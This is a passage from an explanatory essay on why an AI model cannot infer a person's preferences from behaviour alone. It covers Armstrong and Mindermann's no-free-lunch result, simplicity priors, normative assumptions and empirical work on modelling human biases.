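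In a 2020 talk, Armstrong made a similar point with a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences both feed into choice. Someone who erased the labels could put them back the wrong way round, because the two boxes occupy similar places in the diagram. He accepted that knowing the internal structure rules out a huge number of possibilities, but thought that far too many would remain. (He and Mindermann also give an example, about poker, in which the details of a program do seem to reveal what a player is after.)

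### The cost of acting on the wrong reading

An observer who can't tell which reading is true might still look for a plan that does fairly well under all of them. Suppose the assistant takes over both of Dana's choices for a day. Its score is the sum of the two rewards, and its regret is the gap between that score and the best available score, which is 2 under every reading except "she wants nothing".

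If the assistant believes that the morning choice is the error, it chooses takeaway both times. If the evening choice was really the error, each takeaway is worth −1 and the assistant scores −2. Its regret is 2 − (−2) = 4. The table gives the regret for each combination of what the assistant does and what is true.

| What the assistant chooses (morning, evening) | Both wanted | Evening error | Morning error | Wants nothing | Does the opposite |
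|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, takeaway (acts on "both wanted") | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Cooking, cooking (acts on "evening error") | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Takeaway, takeaway (acts on "morning error") | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Takeaway, cooking (acts on "does the opposite") | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin flip each time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If Dana wants nothing, every plan is equally good and none carries any regret. If she wants something, each of the four fixed plans risks a regret of 4, the largest possible. The two plans that correct an error carry this risk even if we exclude silly readings, because they may correct the evening when the morning was the mistake, or the reverse.

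The coin flip does better in the worst case. If the two options in a situation have rewards x and y, with x the larger, a coin flip earns (x + y)/2 on average, which is (x − y)/2 less than the best choice. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, that loss is at most 1. Over two situations, the total loss is at most 2 for every reward function, not just the five in the table.

No plan can guarantee a regret below 2. Any plan, random or not, has some expected score V if Dana wants both of the things she chooses. If she always does the opposite of what she wants, every reward has the opposite sign, so the same plan has an expected score of −V. The best possible score is 2 in either case, so the plan's regrets are 2 − V and 2 + V. These add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more.

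This is a small case of a general bound that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved for a different problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They consider a machine whose reward signal may be faulty, such as a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. If any fault is possible, the robot can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false. For every world the robot might be in, there is another with good and bad reversed and a fault that exactly hides the reversal. A strategy that does well in one of these worlds does badly in the other, so every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

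Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to people. Dana's behaviour replaces the faulty signal, and her planner replaces the fault. The transfer is so direct that one referee, in reports published by NeurIPS (2018), thought this part of the paper added little to the earlier theorem. One small difference is that Armstrong and Mindermann define policies without randomness, so the coin flip belongs to the setting of Everitt and colleagues, who let the agent randomize. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar result for an agent that can occupy one of two states and doesn't know which is valuable. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, and loses half of the attainable value.

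A worst-case bound of this kind gives an absurd reward function as much influence as a sensible one. If the assistant's designers ruled out "she always does the opposite", letting Dana have both her choices would also limit the regret to 2, so there would be no need to decide her dinner by coin flip. Ruling it out seems reasonable, but doing so is an assumption about Dana that, by Theorem 1, can't come from her behaviour.

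### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points that lie in a row, and scientists draw the straight line. The rule might seem to work for Dana too, since "she gets tired and gives in" sounds much simpler than a lifelong policy of acting against her own wishes.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A million nines have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list of digits itself. On this measure, the best explanation of a person is the pair (p, R) with the shortest program.

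Given a program for any policy, however long, a programmer can turn it into three different decompositions by adding very little code. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- The planner returns π regardless of its input, and the reward function is zero everywhere.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
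- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

Apart from the scale of the numbers, these are three of the readings of Dana's day: she wants nothing, she wants what she chose both times, or she always does the opposite of what she wants. The two readings in which she makes an occasional mistake are missing.

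According to Proposition 7, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit. Given the simplest decomposition of Dana's policy π, whatever it may be, a short extra instruction, "run this planner on this reward function", recovers π. Another short instruction turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. Each of those pairs is therefore longer than the simplest decomposition by at most a constant, c, that doesn't depend on how complicated Dana is. If a program for her behaviour ran to a million lines, the extra instructions might take a few dozen.

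A preference for simplicity could therefore lead an assistant to conclude that Dana has never made a mistake, and it would then have no reason to do anything but copy her.

Proposition 8 matters even more for the fridge. Any decomposition (p, R) has a counterpart (−p, −R), in which every reward is reversed and the planner reverses every reward it receives before doing anything else. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. The new planner is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The new program is longer than the old one by little more than two minus signs. Because a second reversal restores the original pair, the old program can't be much longer than the new one either.

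In the reading that the evening is the error, Dana wants cooking at both times, and her planner chooses well in the morning and badly in the evening. Under this reversal, she wants takeaway at both times, and her planner chooses badly in the morning and well in the evening, which is the reading that the morning is the error. So even if the designers dismissed all the degenerate pairs, simplicity would still give them no good reason to prefer either of these two readings, which disagree about which choice to correct.

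*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes more generally that favouring simple models can't rule out that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

Both propositions assume a "reasonable" programming language. Program length depends on the language, and somebody could invent one in which the single character 0 stood for the sensible account of Dana and every rival account needed a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann count a language as reasonable if running a planner, reversing a sign and the other steps in their constructions add only a little length. The threshold for "a little" is a matter of intuition, and what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem. The assumption seems modest for Proposition 8, at least, because the reversed pair will be about as short as the original in any language that can express a minus sign briefly. A language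 designed to prevent that would need a built-in assumption about which of Dana's choices are mistakes.

### Counting running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and some of the degenerate pairs look wasteful. To find the action with the highest reward, the planner has to check each available action. If the reward function is "1 for whatever Dana would do", each check requires simulating Dana again, so with a hundred actions, predicting one choice takes a hundred simulations. A measure that penalized long running times might therefore rule out such pairs.

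In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the length of the program and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. Neither affects the pair in which Dana wants nothing, because its planner ignores the rewards and runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two degenerate pairs are also unaffected if the planner may read the reward function's source code, because it can then recognize the instruction "1 for whatever Dana would do", simulate her once, and output the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, and the shortcut feels like a trick, but the pair in which Dana wants nothing doesn't need it.

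They also reply to other suggestions. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would not exclude the pair with zero rewards, and limiting only the planner's complexity would not exclude the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But someone could divide the situations into two groups, using the zero-reward pair for one and the pair that rewards whatever Dana does for the other. This could split the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion, including equally.

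Most machine-learning systems use regularization, a set of rougher methods that penalize complicated models, instead of minimizing Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who introduced a reposting of Armstrong's essay, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every regularization method, but he took it as suggestive evidence that those methods would fail too. One of the NeurIPS referees was less concerned, arguing that everyone already knew regularization doesn't guarantee the true reward function and that existing methods still perform well enough. That point is fair when the aim is to imitate a skilled driver, but weaker when the aim is to improve on Dana.

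### Whether a sensible explanation is more complex

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proof, that any reasonable decomposition is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9). They call a decomposition reasonable if it matches human judgments about when people are being rational. If they are right, a system that selects for simplicity will choose a degenerate decomposition over a reasonable one. Their arguments for the conjecture are mostly qualitative.

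Their first argument is that a sensible account of a person contains a great deal of detail about mistakes. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. An error model has to include more than the existence of this effect, which psychologists call anchoring. It has to specify how strong the effect is for this person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this. Measured by regret, the person makes no mistakes at all on two of them, and on the other makes an equally bad mistake at every step. (Armstrong and Mindermann give the regret there as −1 per step, but by their own definition it is +1.)

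Their second argument is that people disagree about what counts as rational. They cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people's answers conflict with expected-utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions in a survey can also affect how people report their values. If observers with different backgrounds would decompose the same policy differently, then any one decomposition reflects the observer as well as Dana.

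Finally, philosophers and economists have long tried to find a simple way to infer what people want from what they do, and have failed.

These arguments support the view that Dana's behaviour doesn't single out one sensible account of her, but they are weaker evidence about complexity. Suppose a short program could list every sensible account of Dana, and there were a million of them. Picking one from the list would add only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and 20 bits is very little compared with the size of a program for a whole person. Disagreement alone therefore can't make sensible accounts much more complex. The conjecture holds only if the list itself is hard to generate, and only the history of failed attempts is direct evidence about that.

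The shortest account of a person's behaviour can also be extremely complicated. Dana's behaviour is complicated, and if her brain really produces it by combining wants with habits and lapses, the shortest program for it might include those wants. A sensible decomposition would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and Propositions 7 and 8 do not rule this out.

In the version submitted to NeurIPS, the central argument relied on an explicit assumption that a sensible decomposition contains much more information than the policy. One referee also noticed the gap and complained that the paper didn't justify this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convinced the referee, who raised the paper's score, but the claim is still only a conjecture in the published version.

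Premise 3 does not depend on Conjecture 9. If the conjecture is false, a sensible account of Dana may be among the simplest, but so are its mirror image and the degenerate pairs. Ranking them by simplicity would depend on a few characters of code, and a different programming language could reverse the order.

### A few obvious constraints

Readers of Armstrong's essay raised a more practical objection. They suggested that some behaviour obviously shows what people want or reveals a mistake, and that a few examples might be enough to rule out the absurd interpretations.

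One reader proposed looking for trades that leave a person worse off. Someone swaps an apple and an egg for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. They end up with an apple but no egg, which looks like a mistake whatever apples and eggs are worth. But as the reader acknowledged, this assumes that people value only the goods and not the trading. If the person enjoys haggling, giving up an egg for it may not be a mistake.

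Another reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen that morning. The reader could have made a sandwich or stabbed themselves, and made a sandwich. The reader thought this was surely enough to reject a reward function under which they wanted the stab wound. They suggested collecting many such examples, positive and negative, and using machine learning to find a planner and reward function that fit those examples.

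Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information. Specifying that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational removes the degenerate pairs. But many other strange reward functions would remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one, and excluding each would take more information. He thought that by the time the designers had added enough examples, they would in effect have written the sensible reward function by hand. The reader doubted this, because one example can exclude a large family of reward functions at once, and thought that fairly simple constraints might be enough.

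How many constraints it would take is an empirical question that neither of them settled. But watching someone make a sandwich doesn't provide even the first constraint. The behaviour fits a person who wanted lunch equally as well as one who wanted the wound but usually does the opposite of what they want. The reader rejected the second description because of what they already believed about people who pick up knives in kitchens.

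## Whether the missing assumptions are value judgments

All learning needs assumptions that go beyond the data. A doctor who expects a drug to work next year because it worked last year assumes that bodies will keep responding the same way. A critic of premise 4 can therefore grant that an assistant needs some assumption about Dana but deny that it is a value judgment, since doctors need assumptions too.

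Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They also treat their theorem as an instance of David Hume's is-ought problem, that facts alone imply nothing about what ought to be. In their comparison, Dana's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". But what Dana wants looks like a fact about her, as her blood pressure is, and an "ought" enters only when somebody adds that the assistant should give her what she wants.

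### Assumptions that data cannot correct

A better argument compares what happens when the assumptions are wrong. Suppose a gambler thinks the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a coin is fair rather than weighted to land heads 60 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how much better one hypothesis predicts the tosses than the other. If 600 of the next 1,000 tosses are heads, the weighted hypothesis predicted them better by a factor of (0.6/0.5)⁶⁰⁰ × (0.4/0.5)⁴⁰⁰, or about 560 million. The odds are now more than 500,000 to 1 that the coin is weighted, so the gambler's bad starting assumption no longer matters.

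For Dana, the evening-error and morning-error readings make the same predictions, so the factor is still 1 after fifty years. If her assistant's designers start it with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the morning plan, the odds will stay there. Unlike a wrong assumption about physics, which eventually sends a rocket off course, a wrong split between error and want never produces a failed prediction. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that predicts people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational, and he writes that "It would not be wrong."

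Scientists sometimes choose between theories that no observation can distinguish. *Learning human preferences*, another of Armstrong's essays, mentions matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two very different formulations of quantum theory that turned out to be equivalent. Physicists don't need ethics to choose between them, because they want predictions and both formulations give the same ones. But an assistant's choice between two readings of Dana affects which groceries it buys.

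However, an assumption can be untestable from behaviour and harmful if wrong without being a value judgment. For example, a patient who can't move or speak may be in pain. Her behaviour reveals nothing and a wrong guess could be terrible for her, but whether she is in pain is a question of fact that a brain scan might help to answer. The strongest reply to premise 4 is that some of the missing assumptions about Dana are likewise factual claims about her psychology, which evidence other than her behaviour can test.

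A reader called Veedrac argued along these lines in a comment on Armstrong's essay. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and thinks anyone who denies this is factually wrong. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature, which a scientist can represent with numbers that rise or fall as things get hotter. Neither scale is much simpler than the other, yet some things really are hotter than others. Likewise, the many reward functions that fit a person might show only that there are many ways to write preferences down. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in people, and that it is enough for people to find them in one another. Veedrac asked whether this would still be true of an observer who fully understood conscious experience, and got no answer.

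The analogy is persuasive for agony but less helpful for Dana's dinner, because an observer who understood her experience completely might find that she both enjoys the noodles and cares about being someone who cooks.

### Assuming that people are competent

Many methods for learning preferences assume that people are roughly good at getting what they want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, also relies on an assumption of this kind. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that developers must assume, explicitly or implicitly, a model of how people's preferences arise, and that a poor model risks a poor approximation of what people want. They tested whether they could improve the fit by influencing people to express preferences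 the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues for estimating whether a system is an agent or "just a device". The method gives simple goals a higher prior probability and assumes that an agent takes the best action except in a small fraction of cases, ε, when it acts at random. If ε is 0.1 and Dana has two options, she should choose the worse one 5 per cent of the time. Thirty takeaways in thirty evenings would have a probability of about 21 per cent if she wants takeaway and about 10⁻³⁹ if she wants to cook. The assumption excludes the absurd reading that she always does the opposite of what she wants. But the same arithmetic would show that she wants her morning plan, so here too a regular mistake counts as a preference.

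A commenter under Armstrong's *Reward learning summary* proposed a prior on planners instead. It scores each planner by the average reward it would earn if the reward function were picked at random, and treats planners with higher scores as more probable. The commenter called this an evolutionary prior, since planners that usually achieve their goals are more likely to exist.

Dana's two daily choices show what this achieves. Suppose each option's reward is a random number between −1 and 1. The better of two such numbers averages 1/3 and the worse averages −1/3. A planner that always picks the better option therefore scores 2/3 for the day, and one that always picks the worse scores −2/3. A planner that gets one choice right and the other wrong scores 0, whichever choice it gets wrong. So does a planner that follows a fixed routine and ignores the rewards. If a planner's probability is proportional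 to e raised to its score, the perfect planner is about twice as likely as each of those that score 0. The prior does count against a Dana who always defeats herself. But it favours a Dana who never errs, and it can't separate the two readings that the assistant has to choose between. (The commenter would give simpler reward functions more weight, but simplicity doesn't favour mornings over evenings either.)

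Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, has proposed a definition that avoids the degenerate readings more thoroughly. It asks how hard it is to match an agent's success. Let C stand for complexity, and let D measure how far the agent's supposed beliefs are from a standard starting point. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, where g is greater than zero, if there are beliefs and a goal U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by U satisfies

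C(π′) ≥ D + C(U) + g.

In words, any policy that matches the agent must be considerably more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain the agent. If U is "whatever Dana does", describing U takes about as much information as describing her policy, which leaves almost no room for g. If U counts every outcome as equally good, the simplest possible policy matches her.

However, if U is home cooking, the very simple policy "always cook" does better than Dana, so by this definition she shows no intelligence in pursuing U. An assistant that relied on the definition would tend to miss the goals people most want help with, because they often pursue those goals badly.

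### Limits of memory and computation

Another approach explains mistakes by the time and effort that thinking takes. Someone with little time and an imperfect memory may do best overall by using shortcuts that sometimes go wrong. Researchers call this resource rationality, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends models of human decisions that take such limits into account. Dana might plan each morning from a vague impression of past evenings because checking her record is a nuisance. If so, her plan should change when someone shows her the record.

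This is mostly ordinary psychology, but Dana's response to the record is still part of her policy, so it is evidence of a faulty memory only if one assumes that people revise their plans to serve their goals better. Resource rationality also requires assuming a goal before calling anything a shortcut, since saving effort is worthwhile for her only if she cares little about cooking. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a version in which many biases are the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. They consider it extremely difficult to carry out, and object that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

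### Alice's poker hand

The best support for the psychological reply comes from Armstrong and Mindermann's own paper. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, three kings and two tens. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and be going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

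Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her. One uses the cards to estimate her chance of winning and calls if it is above one half. The other uses Bob's behaviour to estimate that chance and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone reading the first would say Alice wants money, and anyone reading the second would say she wants Bob.

Alice's behaviour in other situations would normally reveal whether she wants love or money. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees that one could look at how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. But by the theorem, there could also be an Alice who wants love and acts in every situation exactly as a lover of money would. People ignore that possibility because such an Alice doesn't fit their idea of a human being.

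The programs are informative only if their labels are accurate. A number that rises with Bob's apparent confidence might be an estimate of how good his cards are or, if Alice takes him for a bluffer, of how bad they are. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* suggests some tests. Calling the number an estimate of Alice's chances would be more reasonable if the program corrected it in the right direction whenever Bob revealed his hand, or if the number rose when Alice's own cards were better. These tests check how the number relates to the world, and they don't depend on anyone's view of money or love.

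For more complicated agents, Armstrong thinks that favouring simple explanations works very well for inferring a mechanism from behaviour, but not for identifying which part of the mechanism to call "preferences". He proposes adding further assumptions, such as that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. That rule has exceptions, since hunger can disappear in ten minutes and a belief in God can last a lifetime. One commenter doubted that preferences have to be a separate part of the mechanism, because observers might infer them from the whole program. Another suggested that an AI might discover the separation by itself if separating goals from everything else makes behaviour easier to describe. For example, when two hockey teams switch ends, the easiest way to describe the change is to keep everything about how they play and swap their goals. Armstrong thought this was worth investigating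 empirically.

The human brain may have a structure that helps identify a person's preferences, though its parts don't come labeled. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a system that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that sets the goals and reward signals for that learning. An assistant might look for Dana's wants in the hardwired part. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* considers this kind of target. Food and some social contact are probably rewarding from birth, whereas people have to learn to value books or ice cream. There is evidence that learning and achievement are rewarding too, so a life rich in these rewards might be good in many respects.

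But Butlin also notes that the brain may use several reward functions, or none. If the brain generates its own reward signals, electrical stimulation of the brain could produce a life that scores extremely well on its reward function. Butlin is wary of any target with that result, because a life that scores well on a good target should be good for the person. Even if neuroscientists find the reward function, we would still need an account of well-being to decide whether an AI should serve it.

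Armstrong's later work has a similar gap. He defines a "proto-preference" as a situation someone models in their head, together with the label of better or worse they give it. He thinks neuroscience could help find these, though a critic replied that current methods are nowhere near good enough. Armstrong also acknowledges that treating the labels as the person's actual preferences is a normative assumption. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he would sort preferences by level, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and combine them from the top down. Dana's wish to be a person who likes cooking would then outrank her appetite for noodles. A brain scan might confirm that she has both preferences, but it couldn't show that one should outrank the other.

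### Reports and shared judgments

Dana can also say what she regrets. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong discusses the assumption that people's regrets are accurate. Regret about a decision is more informative than regret about its outcome. If Dana says the noodles were cold, she may have had bad luck, but if she says she knew at the time that she was making a mistake, she is describing herself as partly irrational. But people lie and misjudge themselves. A designer could train the AI to discount false statements, but people would have to label which ones are false, and their labels would be human statements with the same faults.

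The judgments that people share about one another might be more reliable. Armstrong argues that people call behaviour irrational when it changes for a reason that shouldn't matter. Nobody objects if he prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because time and appetite are good reasons. He then imagines a shopper who will pay more for a product in each of three situations:

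- The shopper has just heard a high random number. Armstrong calls this a bias.
- The seller has paid the shopper a compliment instead of an insult. He puts this somewhere between bias and reason.
- The seller's compliment or insult, and the shopper's response to it, will be broadcast to the world. He calls paying more here perfectly rational.

The shopper does much the same thing each time. The verdicts differ because people think public humiliation is relevant to what someone values and random numbers are not. These verdicts are Armstrong's, and he ran no experiment, but most people would probably agree about the first and last. Dana's case is harder to judge. Time and appetite excuse the change from cereal to curry. Dana's preference also changes with the time of day, but both of her preferences are about the same dinner.

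Armstrong describes learning people's values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because designers could extract the assumptions people already use to interpret one another. An AI that had learned these assumptions could apply them to anybody. A critic replied that the assumptions are as hard to identify in a brain as preferences are. The critic also rejected any design that acts on someone's current judgment of another person's values, since that judgment could rest on bad information or confused philosophy. Armstrong accepted the first point, but thought that both the assumptions and the preferences could be extracted.

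*Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that if an AI already understood human concepts, its designers might only have to tell it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. Armstrong expects the result to be in the right area but to need refining. Much of that research would supply testable facts, such as how much a random number changes people's offers. But a psychologist who calls this effect a bias has already decided that the number shouldn't matter, so the AI would learn the researchers' norms along with their findings.

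### The principle of charity

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before AI assistants existed. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language is completely unknown to them. The interpreter can find out which sentences the speakers accept and when, but what they accept depends on both what the words mean and what the speakers believe. Davidson proposed a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, and works out the meanings from there. David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a person could determine that person's beliefs and desires. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter attributes the beliefs and desires that the person ought to have, given the life they have led.

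Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a related method for predicting behaviour. In a passage Armstrong quotes, Dennett treats an object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals.

Davidson holds that interpretation is impossible without charity. If an interpreter took people to be wrong about almost everything, there would be no reason to think their words were about anything in particular. Charity in this sense doesn't involve approval, so an interpreter can apply it to a swindler. It is a good reason to dismiss the idea that Dana always does the opposite of what she wants, because it is unclear what would make a state a want if it never moved her towards its object. Dismissing that idea doesn't require a view about how she should live.

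But Davidson's charity does little to settle what the assistant should buy. Because it applies to Dana as a whole, an interpreter can count her right about nearly everything and still treat either the morning plan or the evening order as a mistake. The philosopher Richard Grandy suggested attributing to people the errors we would make in their place, but people in Dana's place make both errors, giving in when they are tired and planning too optimistically.

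Lewis's version could break the tie, because "ought" also applies to desires. One can read this as a prediction that people with similar lives will want similar things. If most people with Dana's upbringing care about home cooking, she probably does too, though further evidence could show that she is an exception. But if the interpreter uses the principle to declare that an exception doesn't really want what she seems to want, the principle has become a standard for what is worth wanting.

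People adopt Dennett's intentional stance to predict what something will do, and they can drop it if the predictions fail. As Armstrong points out, an assistant has no such check on which preferences it serves.

### Sorting the assumptions

The candidates differ in what could count against them.

| Assumption | Kind | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana forgets how rarely she cooks | Empirical claim | A memory test |
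| A number in Alice's program estimates her chances | Empirical claim | The way it changes when Bob shows his cards |
| Planners that serve many goals are more likely to evolve | Empirical claim | Evidence from biology |
| Beliefs should fit the evidence | Norm of reasoning | Argument about good reasoning |
| A random number shouldn't affect a price | Norm of reasoning, if the number tells the buyer nothing | A reason to think the number is informative |
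| A wish about one's wishes outranks an appetite | Norm about ends | Another view of what matters |
| A life high in brain reward is a good life | Norm about ends | Another view of what matters |

Some assumptions are of more than one kind. "Dana's regret is accurate" includes an empirical claim, that she is sincere and remembers the evening correctly, and a norm about ends, that her judgment the next morning should take priority over what she wanted the night before. Even the second norm of reasoning in the table depends partly on ends, because it assumes that the buyer doesn't enjoy matching random numbers the way a trader might enjoy haggling. A commenter under *Normative assumptions* wrote that we call such things biases because "those aren't the sort of things we care about."

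Premise 4 is therefore true, but it covers less than it seems to. Psychology can supply many of the missing assumptions once people agree somewhat on what counts as a want. Others are norms of reasoning that people with very different ideas of a good life accept. The value loading that intent alignment was supposed to avoid begins with the norms about ends. How many of those norms an assistant needs depends on how often its principal's wants conflict.

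## What happens when a machine's error model is wrong

An assistant with the wrong error model will act on some of its principal's mistakes, taking them for preferences. It will also correct some real preferences. Machine-learning researchers have tried to measure how much harm this does. Most simulate a person with known preferences and a known bias, show the person's behaviour to a learning program, and check whether the program infers the preferences correctly.

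### Noisy rationality

The standard error model is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better options more often, and that the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = e^(βV(a)) / Σ e^(βV(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b. V is an option's value to the person, including whatever it leads to later, and β is a measure of how reliably they choose. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always take the best option.

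Suppose β is 2 and Dana values cooking at one unit more than takeaway. The formula then gives her an 88 per cent chance of cooking on any evening. If she valued takeaway at one unit more, her chance of cooking would be 12 per cent. Each takeaway order therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers takeaway by e², or about 7.4. If an assistant starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that she prefers cooking, five takeaway orders in a row will shift it to odds of about 22 to 1 that she prefers takeaway, and ten will shift it to about 485,000 to 1. The odds move this far because the formula treats every lapse as a separate accident, and ten separate accidents in a row are very unlikely. But if Dana gives in for the same reason each evening, the ten orders are closer to one mistake repeated ten times.

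Steinhardt and Evans (2017) worked through a similar case in a post on misspecification, which means using a model that doesn't match the process behind the data. A simulated writer has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days of waiting, the standard model assigns a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than the effort of writing it. When she writes it, the model's estimate returns roughly to where it began, because the model can explain the whole sequence only by assuming that she acts very randomly.

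They compared this with a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 now. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two are worth $3.44 and $3.23 now. Such a person plans to wait for the larger reward, then takes the smaller one when the day comes. The model that allowed for this never assigned a high probability to the writer not caring.

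More accurate prediction may not correct the standard model. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring jobs predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A program that identifies the goal but is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it could easily predict fewer days correctly.

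### Building the mistake into the model

If researchers know which mistake a person tends to make, they can include it in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Its simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. A "naive" walker sets off for the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop, and gives in. A "sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Given a walker's route, the program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise.

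In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two trips out of three. A model that did not allow for time-inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. The model that did allow for it gave a 0.59 probability that the walker preferred the café, because one of the trips looked like a detour to avoid temptation. The researchers had no true answer to compare this with, so they asked 50 people, 54 per cent of whom thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is hardly distinguishable from an even split.

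People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. Participants who had seen the walker go to the café twice favoured temptation as the explanation for the doughnuts. Those who knew nothing about the walker's past more often suggested that the walker liked that shop or didn't know about a nearer one. Evans and colleagues define a preference as the value an option has before any discounting for delay. This definition is reasonable, but it excludes the pull of a nearby doughnut from the walker's preferences by assumption.

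Other mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan a few steps, act, and then plan again. In one of its puzzles, a player wants one of three gems behind locked doors and has keys that work only once. A short-sighted player may waste a key and put the gem out of reach for good. Noisy rationality assumes that the player has already worked out the value of every position, so wasting the key looks like strong evidence that the player never wanted that gem.

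Three quarters of the way through each game, the new program's first guess was right 74 per cent of the time in the gem puzzle, against 33 per cent for a standard program, which is no better than chance. In a game of spelling words with blocks, the new program scored 91 per cent and the standard one 56. In a simple taxi game, the standard program did better, with 92 per cent against 67. Much of its shortfall in the first two games arose because it often couldn't finish its calculations. When the researchers gave it the player's route in advance, it scored 80 per cent on the gems and 96 per cent on the words. The new program's guesses were still much closer to those of human observers, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.51, though only eight people took part.

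A follow-up, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), separated mistakes in goals, plans and actions. A player who spells "paer" has the goal wrong, and one who drops a block in the wrong place has made an action mistake. In one gem puzzle, the player wasted a key needed for the red gem. Human observers recognized at that moment that the player wanted the red gem, although they could see that the player would never get it. The noisy-rational model instead shifted towards inferring that the player wanted the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. But when the only mistakes were in actions, the model that covered all three kinds did slightly worse than models that covered only action mistakes.

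### Learning the mistake from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so it would help if a program could learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) begins with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that attributes the missed deadline to a taste for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

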